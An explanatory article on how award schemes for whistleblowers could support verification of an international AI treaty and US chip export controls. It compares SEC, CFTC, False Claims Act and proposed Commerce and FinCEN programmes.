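# Bounty awards for reporting violations of an international AI agreement

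## What an award for reporting AI treaty violations would be

An award, or bounty, for reporting a treaty violation is money that an authority pays to a person whose information exposed the violation. In the United States, people who report securities fraud or tax evasion can already receive a share of what the government recovers. No authority offers an award for exposing a breach of an international AI agreement, because no such agreement is in force. Researchers have proposed several, which would rely on people inside AI projects to reveal what satellites and inspectors would miss. Some of these researchers also mention paying such people, mostly in a line or two.

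Suppose a group of states (the "parties") has agreed to cap the size of AI training runs and to declare every large collection of AI chips. An engineer in one of these states installs cooling equipment for data centres. Her firm sends her to a hall on an industrial estate, where she counts racks for about a thousand high-end AI chips. Her government's declaration does not list the hall. The cooling load stays near its maximum day and night, as it would during a long training run, though other heavy uses of the chips would look much the same to her.

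That makes her an insider, a person who learns of a violation through work for the organisation committing it or for one of its suppliers. She could report the address, the number of racks, the power draw and the name on the delivery notes. This is original information if it comes from her own knowledge or analysis and the authority did not already have it.

Where she should report the hall depends on who runs it. If a company is hiding it from the government, she can go to a national regulator, as long as her country has an implementing law, a national law that makes breaches of the treaty punishable there. If the government itself runs the hall, she should go instead to another country in the treaty or to the treaty body, the international organisation that monitors compliance. Her report may lead to a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice after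 a specific allegation. If they find the chips and an award is on offer, she becomes a claimant by applying for it.

### Protection, compensation and award

Only an award can leave someone who reports a violation financially better off than if she had kept quiet. Suppose she expects reporting to cost her five years' pay, or $1 million. Protection, such as a ban on dismissing her, a confidential reporting channel or an offer of asylum, makes that loss smaller or less likely. If it halves the chance that she loses her job, her expected loss falls to $500,000. Compensation, such as back pay, covers whatever she still loses, and at most returns her to where she began.

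Compensation and awards also depend on different facts. An insider can claim compensation if someone retaliated against her, even if her information proved useless, whereas she can claim an award only if her information was correct and useful, whether or not anyone retaliated. An award scheme can therefore pay an insider who lost nothing and reject one who lost her career. A treaty that relied on awards alone would give no help to people who reported honestly but turned out to be mistaken.

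### What states might agree to

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sorts possible AI agreements into five families. States could transfer knowledge to one another, transfer resources such as chips, pool resources for a common goal, prepare jointly for AI emergencies, or regulate the development and use of AI under shared rules. Awards matter most for the last family, because a party can gain by secretly breaking shared rules while the others follow them. Such rules are also hard to check. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could after five years of serious effort.

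A state can show inspectors what it has far more easily than it can show that it has nothing else. It can give a credible account of one research team's work and still have no good way to prove that there isn't a second, hidden team. A member of the hidden team, or a contractor who wired its building, could reveal that it exists. This is the best reason to want insiders to come forward, whether or not one favors paying them. Harack and colleagues were pessimistic about governing AI through its workforce and called the monitoring of relevant people "likely infeasible". Their doubt applies to schemes in which inspectors track researchers, but an award needs no list of researchers because people who know of a violation come forward themselves.

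The most detailed text of such an agreement is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Under this draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

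An H100 running at half its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic performs about 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, sixteen of them would take about two years to reach the cap, while the thousand chips in the engineer's hall would pass it in under twelve days. A report that arrives a month late may therefore prove a violation but can't prevent it.

Scher and colleagues wrote out the clauses of an international AI agreement in full, so their text is the best place to see what a treaty might offer an insider. They acknowledged in November 2025 that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

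### Article X of the draft treaty

Article X deals with intelligence, insiders and inspections. Its opening clause on insiders establishes "protections, incentives, and assistance" for anyone who, in good faith, gives the coalition or a party credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation. Violations include concealed chips, undeclared data centres, prohibited training and falsified declarations. The clause covers employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers and public officials, so the cooling engineer would qualify. It also covers relatives and close associates who help them or are at risk because of the report.

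The clauses that follow require parties to prohibit and prevent retaliation, including dismissal, blacklisting, visa cancellation and imprisonment. Confidentiality agreements are void to the extent that they would prevent a protected report. The treaty body must maintain secure channels that allow anonymous reports, and each party must set up a domestic channel that connects to them. Parties must also offer insiders and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, with travel documents and safe transit. A party that mistreats an insider commits a further violation of the treaty.

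These clauses mention "incentives" but specify no sum or percentage, no fund, and no procedure for making a claim. Scher and colleagues discussed money only in their commentary. In the notes on Article IX, which covers the verification of research bans, they suggested that states could offer "asylum and financial incentives" to whistleblowers. In the notes on Article X, they raised the idea again and noted the objection that other people may see such offers as "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". They used the word "compensate" there, but they meant an additional incentive, so the payment would be an award.

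That objection is political and has some force. A government that accepts a duty not to punish informants gives up a power over its own citizens. If it accepts awards, it also lets outsiders pay for its secrets, and it may refuse to sign for that reason. But the draft already asks parties to tolerate asylum for informants, which is also an inducement, and perhaps a larger one than cash for someone in an authoritarian state. As precedents, Scher and colleagues cited American laws that admitted up to a hundred defectors a year from 1949 and offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union in 1992. A state willing to let its weapons engineers leave with their families and their knowledge has already accepted most of what an award would require.

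Two other provisions may conflict, which could weaken the protections any award would depend on. The treaty body must pass all the information it receives to the United States and China unfiltered, so that each can make its own assessment. It must also keep insiders' identities secret unless disclosure is strictly necessary. An American who reports an American violation, or a Chinese engineer who reports a Chinese one, would have to trust the treaty body to hide their identity from their own government while passing on everything else they reported. Even with the name removed, a first-hand description of the inside of one hall may point to a handful of people.

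The other provision covers challenge inspections, which need the consensus of the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. If consensus includes the accused, either country could block an inspection of its own territory, and the engineer's information would go unconfirmed. *Article X*, an online version of the text from If Anyone Builds It, requires only a majority. A majority of a two-member council is still both members, but on a larger council no single country would have a veto. In both versions the host state must give access within 24 hours of the call for an inspection. A scheme that paid only after an inspection would thus make the insider's award depend on a vote by governments, possibly including the one she had accused.

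### What other proposals offer insiders

An earlier paper, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), lists "financial incentives for verified information" among five ways for governments to encourage insiders to report violations, along with legal support, job protection, anonymous channels and cooperation across borders. It groups whistleblowers with satellite images and customs data as sources that a state can use without the consent of the state it suspects. On that view, a treaty need not mention awards, since any party could offer them. Wasil and colleagues also note that a violator can respond by tightening secrecy and keeping the organisation small.

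*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year, while most of the methods it reviews would need years of research first. Its short description of such a programme relies on two forms of protection: asylum guarantees and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. The rating reflects how quickly states could set up a programme, not whether anybody in a closely guarded project would use it.

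The fullest account of how reporting could work in practice is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, most of them at RAND, an American policy research organisation. It describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on hardware, such as security features in chips, and three on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Ordinary encrypted messaging will not protect an employee whose computer the state has compromised or whose desk is under a camera, so the paper proposes that the inspected state regularly send relevant staff to a building that the inspecting side has secured. There, an employee could check the official declarations against what she knows from her work. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that its length would not identify an informant.

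Baker and colleagues listed financial rewards among the possible incentives for reporting, along with asylum, training and a workplace culture that favours it. Because rewards might tempt people to invent allegations, they suggested paying only for those that someone can confirm independently. They also doubted that any of these incentives would be enough if a determined state compartmentalised the work and chose its staff for loyalty.

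The seriousness of that doubt depends on how many people a violation needs. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, and such lists leave out most of the people who build and run data centres. They noted that construction crews, maintenance and security staff, chip and energy suppliers, and finance and procurement officers could also have relevant knowledge of a hidden data centre. A state can vet fifty researchers for loyalty, but it will find it much harder to vet everyone in these groups, and a large award could be worth more to them than their careers. The number of people needed may shrink as AI systems take over engineering work, though Baker and colleagues expected that some builders, maintenance staff and managers would remain.

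In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) recommended rewards separately from protection and argued that an insider should receive a percentage of the sanction collected. They started from the 10–30% that American financial regulators pay and favoured a higher percentage unless AI sanctions were large enough to make up the difference. They also suggested that an international programme could deter states from breaking an agreement by making discovery more likely. However, the evidence behind the formula is mostly domestic, with nearly three-quarters of their 30 cases taking place in the United States. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal procedure that could have paid them.

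The agreement among these proposals is weaker evidence than it might seem, because they come from a small group of people. Mauricio Baker worked on two of the studies, and Aaron Scher is an author of the draft treaty, the 2024 review and the Oxford report. Nobody in the group has been able to test an award on a treaty violation.

### A share of what?

The percentage formula is hard to apply when the violator is a state. Beri and Baker's model is a sanction-linked award, which an authority sets as a share of the fine or other money it collects from the violator. The similar American qui tam suit lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what the court recovers. Both work because the defendant is usually a firm whose bank account a court can reach.

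Under Article XI of the draft treaty, the Executive Council can respond to a party's violation by requiring more monitoring, requiring the party to give up AI hardware, calling for sanctions, or recommending "protective actions", which range up to sabotage and military strikes on chip clusters. It cannot impose a fine, so an award for reporting the violation could not be set as a share of one, such as 30 per cent.

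Surrendered hardware is the closest thing the treaty has to a source of award money. At the 2025 price, the thousand chips in the engineer's hall would be worth about $31 million, and a tenth of that would be a substantial award. But Article XI has no provision for selling the chips or sharing the proceeds, and a state that had defied the treaty to acquire them might not hand them over.

An award is easier to arrange when the violator is private. Article IX obliges each party to have a domestic agency that penalises people and organisations for prohibited research. If those penalties include fines, an implementing law could give the insider a share, much as American law does now. That would work for the engineer if a company had built the hall without the government's knowledge. If the government had ordered it, the agency collecting the fine would be part of the government that broke the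 agreement.

In that case she would need a fixed-sum award, which does not depend on any fine and whose amount or ceiling the payer announces in advance. The money would have to come from the treaty body or another party. An award from a rival government would be very hard to tell apart from a payment to defect.

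## What the SEC, CFTC and False Claims Act pay for, and how much

The 10–30% that Beri and Baker took as their starting point comes from two American regulators. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices the markets in stocks and bonds, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) polices those in futures and other derivatives. Both pay insiders for information but decide for themselves whether to investigate, whom to charge and when to settle. The False Claims Act, an 1863 law against defrauding the federal government, lets an insider bring the lawsuit herself and keep a share of the proceeds.

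### How the SEC and CFTC pay

The SEC must pay an award when someone voluntarily gives it original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with monetary sanctions above $1 million. Under the statute, the awards in a case must total between 10% and 30% of the money collected. The CFTC's *Whistleblower Award Determination* (2026), a proposal to amend its award rules, gives the same threshold and range.

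The $1 million threshold applies to the money that the violator has to pay, but the award percentage applies only to the money collected. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who explained a complicated group of companies to investigators, identified key witnesses and saved the staff significant time. The SEC paid no award because it had collected nothing by the time of its final order.

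If the SEC fines a firm $40 million and collects $25 million, the award is $2.5 million at 10%, $5 million at 20% and $7.5 million at 30%. Even the highest award is less than 19% of the $40 million fine. If the firm later pays the other $15 million, the claimant gets the same percentage of that money.

Whether an insider qualifies for an SEC award depends on how the SEC defines "voluntary", "original information" and "led to". *Other definitions*, a page of the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), gives the definitions. Information is voluntary only if she provides it before the SEC, or another authority investigating the matter, asks her about it. Answering an informal question is too late, even if she had no obligation to reply. Information is also not voluntary if she already had a legal duty to report it to the SEC.

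To count as original, a whistleblower's information must be her own and new to the SEC. It can include an analysis of public documents if the analysis reveals something that is not generally known. If the SEC already knows some of the facts, she can still qualify by providing details that materially add to them.

A whistleblower's information "led to" a successful action if it was specific, credible and timely enough to make SEC staff open an investigation, and the SEC then won a case based at least partly on conduct she reported. If an investigation was already under way, she must have contributed significantly to its success. If an insider reports to her own company first and goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her information as if it had received it on the day she told the company.

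The SEC then chooses the percentage, using the factors listed in eCFR's *Criteria for determining amount of award*. Four can raise it: the significance of the information, the claimant's help during the case, the SEC's interest in deterring that kind of violation, and the claimant's use of the company's reporting system. Three can lower it: taking part in the wrongdoing, waiting unreasonably long to report, and interfering with internal compliance. The rules give these factors no numerical weights. In fiscal year 2025 the SEC reduced eight awards for delay and four for culpability. It also said that its interest may be high when part of a violation happens abroad, because its staff struggle to gather evidence there without an insider's help. The same reasoning would favour a high award for reporting a hidden data centre in a closed country.

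For most awards, the SEC no longer needs to weigh all these factors. Since December 2020 it has presumed that a claimant should get the full 30% if that would come to $5 million or less and none of the three negative factors applies. It can still pay less if she gave only limited help or if a maximum award would be against the public interest. According to SEC staff guidance, about 75% of past awards were under the $5 million limit. The CFTC has adopted a similar presumption that takes effect on 16 October 2026, according to the National Law Review's *CFTC Final Rule Establishes 30% Presumption for Some Whistleblower Awards* (2026). The CFTC expects it to cover about 82% of successful claims.

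A $5 million award at 30% corresponds to about $16.66 million collected. Above that point the presumption no longer applies, and the award can drop sharply. An insider whose case brings in $16 million can expect $4.8 million. If it brings in $25 million, as in the example above, the agency has to weigh the factors and could pay as little as $2.5 million. The SEC may consider the dollar size of an award only as a reason to increase it, which should make such a drop less likely, but the CFTC's rules list "potential adverse incentives from oversize awards" among the factors.

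The CFTC wanted the presumption because its staff were spending as much effort setting the exact percentage for small awards as for large ones. It also expected more predictable awards to encourage reporting. Predictability would matter even more to someone reporting a treaty violation, who may have to decide whether to leave her country before anyone has judged how significant her information is.

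### How a False Claims Act suit works

The False Claims Act covers false claims for federal money, such as a clinic's bills for treatment it never gave. A nurse who knows about the bills can file a qui tam suit on behalf of herself and the government. She files it under seal, which keeps it secret at first, and the government must investigate. The government can then join the suit and take charge, or leave her to continue alone.

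The False Claims Act gives a whistleblower 15–25% of the proceeds if the government pursues her case and 25–30% if it does not, according to the National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality of the False Claims Act’s Qui* (2025). On proceeds of $25 million, she would receive $3.75 million to $6.25 million with the government's help and $6.25 million to $7.5 million without it. The higher range pays her for running the case and for the risk of losing it.

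The right to continue alone is the main difference from the SEC model, in which a report goes no further if the agency ignores it. People who file qui tam suits use this right often. *Eleventh Circuit Hears Argument On False Claims Act Qui Tam Constitutionality* (Gorton, 2025) reports a judge's remark that the government declines to join upwards of 80% of them. Private persons also filed 15,246 of the 21,480 False Claims Act actions (71%) between the Act's 1986 reform and September 2022, with recoveries of more than $50 billion, according to Mondaq's *Previewing Appellate Arguments On Whether The False Claims Act's Qui Tam Provisions*.

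That independence has also led to constitutional challenges to qui tam suits. In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov, a family doctor, sued her employer and several health insurers, alleging that they exaggerated patients' illnesses to collect more from Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. In September 2024 a federal judge in Florida dismissed her case. The judge reasoned that someone who chooses whom to sue on the government's behalf, and on what theory, exercises the power of a federal officer. Zafirov had not been appointed by the president, a court or the head of a department, as the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires for such officers.

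The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida and two neighbouring states, unanimously reversed that decision on 1 September 2026. It held that a person who brings a qui tam suit is not an officer because she does not occupy a "continuing position" established by law (National Law Review, *Back to Status Quo*). Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) lists four other appeals courts that had already rejected the same challenge.

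However, the appeals court sent the case back to Florida for a decision on two other arguments, both based on the president's control over the execution of the laws. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* notes that further challenges are pending in two other appeals courts. Three Supreme Court justices have also shown interest in the question. An American implementing law that let private persons sue over treaty violations would invite the same challenge, but a law modelled on the SEC programme would avoid it because a government agency brings the case.

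### Which rules would need rewriting

An implementing law could copy the SEC's rules for cases where a company hides chips from its government, but several of those rules would exclude the informants a treaty most needs. The clearest example is the requirement that information be voluntary. Under the SEC's definition, an engineer who revealed a hidden hall during one of the regular staff interviews that Baker and colleagues proposed would lose her award because the inspector asked first. If the implementing law also required all staff to report violations, none of them could qualify. A treaty would need to treat information as voluntary unless the authority already had specific grounds to suspect that site and asked the informant about it.

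Another SEC rule disqualifies information if a US court finds that the claimant obtained it by committing a crime. That is reasonable when the courts are independent of the violator. If a treaty copied the rule, a government could make it a crime to photograph its data centres, then cancel an engineer's award by convicting her in its own courts. The treaty's rule should therefore not depend on the accused state's law. It could instead list the methods that disqualify a claimant, such as violence or breaking into computers.

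The SEC generally doesn't pay awards for what compliance staff and internal auditors learn through their work, so that companies can investigate themselves, but it lifts this exclusion 120 days after they tell senior managers. At an AI company, these employees would check the chip declarations. A thousand H100s can pass the draft treaty's cap on training in under twelve days, so a compliance officer who waited 120 days would report the run more than three months after it broke the cap. The SEC makes exceptions for conduct that would obstruct an investigation or seriously harm investors' finances. An AI law would need one for a prohibited run that has started or is about to.

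An award scheme modelled on the SEC's would also leave out fines collected in other countries. The SEC can base an award partly on money collected in "related actions" by other authorities, but under the statute those authorities must be American. The SEC may also share an insider's information with foreign regulators. A foreign regulator could use her report to collect a large fine, and the SEC would pay her nothing for it. If the owner of a hidden data hall had subsidiaries in five countries, each party's implementing law would have to count the others' fines, or her award would depend on which country acted first.

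### Paying when an authority collects a fine

A treaty could make payment depend on whether a fine is collected under national law, whether the treaty body confirms a violation, or whether the information proves useful, even if nobody establishes a breach. This condition matters more than the award percentage because it determines which honest reports earn nothing.

Paying an award only after a fine is collected sets a high bar, because the information must have held up in a legal process and the violator must have been able to pay. An agency that pays awards out of fines also has little reason to reward a rumour. A collected fine is the best trigger for an award when the violator is private, and lawmakers can start from the text of American statutes already tested in practice.

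An award set as a percentage of the sanctions collected would pay the least for the reports that prevent the most harm. If an engineer's warning stops a training run before it begins, the company may face a small fine or none. Suppose the agency collects a $5 million fine after an early report, or $40 million after a late one. At 30%, the whistleblower would receive $1.5 million for the early report. The late report would bring $4 million even if the agency cut the percentage to 10% for the delay. The SEC's rules discourage waiting, but they can't reliably make it unprofitable. An implementing law could set a minimum award for preventing a violation, and could count the market value of confiscated chips as part of the sanction.

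A collected fine fails completely as a trigger when a government runs the hall, because there would be no fine.

### Paying when the treaty body confirms a violation

The treaty body could instead pay a fixed award after an inspection confirms the report. This rewards accuracy, requires no court and works whether a company or a state is responsible.

Whether a tip earns an award depends heavily on what inspectors have to confirm. They can confirm that a hall contains undeclared chips by counting them. To prove that the chips were used for a prohibited training run, they need evidence about past computation, which Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify. The cooling engineer could describe the racks accurately and know nothing about the software. She would earn an award for exposing undeclared chips but might not earn one for exposing prohibited training.

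The accused state can defeat this trigger by blocking the inspection or by moving the chips before the inspectors arrive. Suppose the award is $5 million, the treaty body inspects after half of all true reports, and inspectors find the chips still there in 60% of those inspections. An engineer who tells the truth then has a 30% chance of an award, so the offer is worth $1.5 million to her on average. If reporting would cost her $2 million, she would lose $500,000 on average, even though the advertised award is more than twice what reporting would cost her.

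A treaty could improve an insider's chances of an award by accepting other kinds of confirmation, such as electricity records, shipping documents or a second insider's independent account. It could also treat a refused inspection as confirmation. That would stop a government from blocking awards by keeping inspectors out, but it would also reward false reports about military sites, which a government may refuse to open even when it has no hidden chips.

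### Paying for useful information

If the treaty body rewarded useful information, the engineer could be paid even if nobody entered the hall. Analysts might use her report to decide where to point a satellite, or to find a chip supplier whose records reveal a different site. The treaty body could also pay her quickly, while she still needs money to move or hire a lawyer.

But whoever pays would decide how useful a report is, and that is a subjective judgment. A rival government may find any accusation useful if it embarrasses the accused. It may also undervalue a true report because its intelligence service claims to have known already, which the engineer can't check. The SEC has a milder version of this problem when it decides whether information was new to it, but American claimants can appeal a refusal to a federal appeals court.

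Paying without proof would also attract fabricated reports. Even the SEC, which pays only after a successful case, received about 12,000 of its roughly 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025 from two people. An AI treaty body would have fewer staff to sort through reports, and each mistake could send inspectors into a suspicious country needlessly. For this reason, it is sensible to pay only for allegations that someone can confirm independently, as Baker and colleagues suggest.

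For violations by states, a split payment is probably best. Under the SEC's test of what "led to" a successful case, the information must be good enough to start an investigation, and the investigation must succeed. A treaty could pay part of the award at each stage. On a $5 million award, the treaty body might pay $500,000 once it had requested an inspection because of the report and checked at least one important detail against another source. It would pay the other $4.5 million when it confirmed that there were undeclared chips.

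The engineer would then get something even if her government blocked the inspection, and someone who invented a report could never collect most of the money. The early payment would still tempt people who live near a real data centre, and can describe it convincingly, to invent a report. The treaty body could keep that payment small, but it should be large enough that an honest insider can afford to rely on it.

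### Could an insider sue a state?

A qui tam suit could work against a company, but the law implementing the agreement would have to create a penalty for false chip declarations and let private parties sue for it. The False Claims Act would not be enough, because such a declaration is not in itself a claim for federal money. Suing could also identify the whistleblower publicly, as it did Zafirov, whose case bears her name. The SEC, by contrast, accepts anonymous reports through a lawyer and requires the claimant's identity only before it pays.

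Qui tam would fail where a government hides its own data centre. An engineer who reported it would be suing on behalf of the state that broke the treaty, and under the American model that state could take over the case and dismiss it. A foreign court would be little help, because national courts generally refuse to judge other states for acts of government. The engineer could not bring the case to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, because it hears disputes only between states.

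States could change this by agreeing in advance to let a tribunal hear such claims. Many investment treaties already allow foreign companies to take a state to arbitration on that basis. But an investor claims compensation for its own losses, while the engineer would be claiming on behalf of all the other parties. The tribunal would need a fixed scale of penalties, because it could hardly calculate how much a secret training run had harmed them. It would also need a source of money to collect from, such as deposits the parties paid when they joined. A government that finds awards hard to accept is unlikely to agree to a tribunal, fixed penalties and deposits as well.

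The more useful part of qui tam for a treaty is that an insider can proceed when officials do nothing. A treaty could preserve some of this without a lawsuit by requiring the treaty body to vote on an inspection within three days of receiving a credible report, and to publish the votes after any inspection. Members could still refuse, but they could no longer ignore a report without anyone knowing. Publishing the votes earlier would warn the violator. Even with the delay, under the draft treaty the United States or China would learn of a vote on inspecting its own territory before the inspectors set out.

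## Awards for reporting smuggled AI chips and sanctions breaches

A U.S. Senate bill, the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026), comes closer to an award for AI violations than any existing programme. It would let the Commerce Department pay people whose information exposes breaches of American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. Although these controls are one country's policy rather than a treaty, the officials who enforce them must find out where chips are in countries they can't search freely, as any future treaty body would have to.

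### Why smuggling is hard to detect

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces US export controls. Chips may pass through a server builder, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a data centre, and neither BIS nor the manufacturer can reliably tell who ends up with them. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) argued for paying informants. At the time, BIS had a budget of $191 million and one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Authorities in Singapore had just arrested three people suspected of diverting AI servers worth twice that budget. An anonymous tip led to the arrests, according to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Grunewald works.

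BIS also missed a much larger breach. Huawei, a Chinese company under American sanctions, used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million AI chip dies (the pieces of silicon that go into finished chips) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TechInsights, a private research firm, discovered the breach when it took a Huawei chip apart and recognised TSMC's work, but TSMC had already shipped millions of dies by then.

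Enforcement has since strengthened. BIS completed 1,840 checks on buyers in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*, and penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. IAPS adds that Congress raised the bureau's funding by 23% for 2026. But a visit to the declared buyer can show only that the chips are missing, while someone who worked in the warehouse may know which lorry took them.

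An insider can also help to prove a case by providing evidence that the company knew about the violation, such as an email in which a sales manager names the real buyer. Grunewald notes that BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties without evidence of knowledge, which a photograph of chips in the wrong country doesn't provide.

### Who could claim, and how

The Senate's text covers anyone whose original information leads to a fine, including non-US citizens, which matters because most export violations happen abroad. It excludes federal employees acting within their duties and individuals on any of three lists: the Treasury's list of people under sanctions, Commerce's list of people barred from exporting, and the Entity List of foreign parties subject to special export restrictions. The Entity List consists mostly of companies and institutions, but the bill excludes only individuals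 who are themselves listed, so a technician at a listed company could still claim an award.

People could report through a secure website or anonymously, but they might have to identify themselves to be paid, as at the SEC. Commerce would have 60 days after receiving a report to decide whether it was credible and, if so, open a formal investigation. It would have to update the informant within 90 days and at least every 90 days after that, but could leave out anything that might compromise an investigation, including whether one existed.

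A deadline for the first decision would improve the SEC model, which lets officials leave a report unanswered. But 60 days would be too long for a treaty on AI training, because a thousand H100 chips could complete five training runs at the draft treaty's cap in that time.

The promise of confidentiality is weaker abroad. Commerce could give foreign police information that identifies an informant, subject to whatever assurances of confidentiality it considered appropriate. An informant at a Malaysian reseller would therefore have to trust both American officials and any Malaysian officials they involved.

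Under the bill, Commerce, like the SEC, generally could not pay awards for information that compliance and internal audit staff learn through their work. The bill has exceptions similar to the SEC's for significant financial harm, obstruction of an investigation, and information that staff reported internally at least 120 days earlier. These exceptions suit securities fraud better than smuggling. A compliance officer who learns that chips will be shipped to a military laboratory tomorrow may not qualify for the financial harm exception, because the shipment threatens security but not necessarily anyone's finances.

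The exceptions also apply to information obtained by committing a crime, because the bill places both exclusions in the same clause. Under a literal reading, an employee who stole files could claim an award 120 days after showing them to her supervisor. IAPS suggests limiting the exceptions to compliance staff.

### How much an informant could receive

The award would be 10–30% of the fine that Commerce collects. BIS can impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction, so the fine for smuggling a thousand H100s worth $31 million could reach $62 million. The award would then be about $6 million to $19 million.

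Under the Senate's text, however, Commerce "may pay" an award but does not have to, whereas the SEC must pay one when a claimant meets the conditions. The text also sets out no appeal against a refusal. An engineer deciding whether to risk her job therefore could not count on the $6 million minimum, even if she were certain that the government would collect the whole fine.

The bill also has a gap when the government seizes the chips. Its statement of purpose covers information that leads to either a fine or the forfeiture of property, but its eligibility rule and award percentage refer only to fines. If officers seized the $31 million of chips at a port and the reseller had no money to pay a fine, the informant would, on a literal reading, receive nothing. This is a serious omission, since forfeitures in BIS cases came to more than $81 million in fiscal year 2025, compared with $108 million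 in civil penalties and $84 million in criminal fines.

Typical fines are also much smaller than the smuggling cases suggest. BIS completed 53 civil enforcement actions that year. One $95 million penalty, against the American software company Cadence Design Systems for exports to China, appears to account for most of the $108 million. If so, the other 52 averaged about $250,000, and 30% of that is $75,000.

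Some violations bring no fine. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, over suspected chip smuggling. The investigation continued until lawyers for Nvidia, which makes the chips, contacted the agents, and the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. In November 2026 it put Megaspeed on the Entity List, a severe commercial penalty, but one that would earn an informant nothing under the Senate's text.

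### How the versions differ

Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the first version of the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* in the U.S. Senate in April 2025, and the House version followed later that year. All three texts set the award at 10–30% of the fine collected but differ on several other terms.

| | Senate, as introduced | Senate, as passed | House, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
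| Duty to pay | "may pay" | "may pay" | "shall pay" |
| Minimum fine | None | None | Over $1 million |
| Lists that exclude a claimant | Treasury sanctions list | Three lists | Three lists |
| Updates to the informant | Every 30 days | Every 90 days | After 60 days, then every 180 |
| Limit on investigations | 180 days, unless particularly complex | "Reasonable" time | "Reasonable" time |
| Forfeiture in the programme's purpose | No | Yes | Yes, if it brings the award fund net proceeds |
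| Report under penalty of perjury | Not required | Required for an award | Not required |

Only the House version has the $1 million threshold, which would exclude most ordinary export cases if the 2025 average is a guide. But the threshold would rarely change the decision of someone whose career is at risk. An engineer who expects reporting to cost her $1 million needs a fine of at least $3.3 million to break even, even if she receives 30% of it, so the House's guarantee of payment is worth more to her than the Senate's lack of a threshold. The Senate version might suit a warehouse worker who risks less and knows about a smaller shipment.

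### Has the bill become law?

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version in April 2026, as the law firm Paul Weiss notes. The Senate passed its version unanimously on 20 May. Neither appears to have become law by early December.

The bill's best remaining chance was the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three other chip bills to it, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of more advanced chips to China, the Match Act would restrict chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to track chips sent abroad. The report does not mention the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, and the final defence text had not yet come out. If the bill does not pass before the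 current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The Treasury's programme for money laundering and sanctions

The Treasury already has a programme that covers some chip smuggling. Its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) accepts reports on violations of four laws. The most relevant are the Bank Secrecy Act, which deals with money laundering, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions. The second act is also the legal basis for limits on American investment in certain Chinese technology, so a report about forbidden funding for an AI company could qualify.

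The main export-control law is not among the four laws FinCEN covers, so a tip about smuggled chips qualifies only if the smugglers also broke one of those four. A bank employee might notice that a reseller used front companies to disguise its payments, which could support a money-laundering case. But if the reseller paid openly and sold the chips to a Chinese start-up that was not under sanctions, FinCEN might have no basis for an award. The Treasury or the Justice Department must also take its own action. According to IAPS, a civil penalty from BIS alone is not enough, although BIS has encouraged informants to report to FinCEN.

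In March 2026 FinCEN proposed detailed rules for the programme. The award range and the $1 million threshold would match the SEC's, and directors and compliance staff would generally have to wait 120 days before submitting a tip. People who took part in the wrongdoing would lose their award only if a court convicted them of a related crime.

FinCEN would exclude forfeited property when calculating awards. Paul Weiss points out that the Justice Department, in a separate pilot programme, bases awards solely on forfeited property. If the government seized $31 million of chips and collected a $5 million fine, FinCEN could pay at most $1.5 million, while the Justice Department would base its award on the $31 million. An informant's award could therefore depend on which legal route prosecutors chose.

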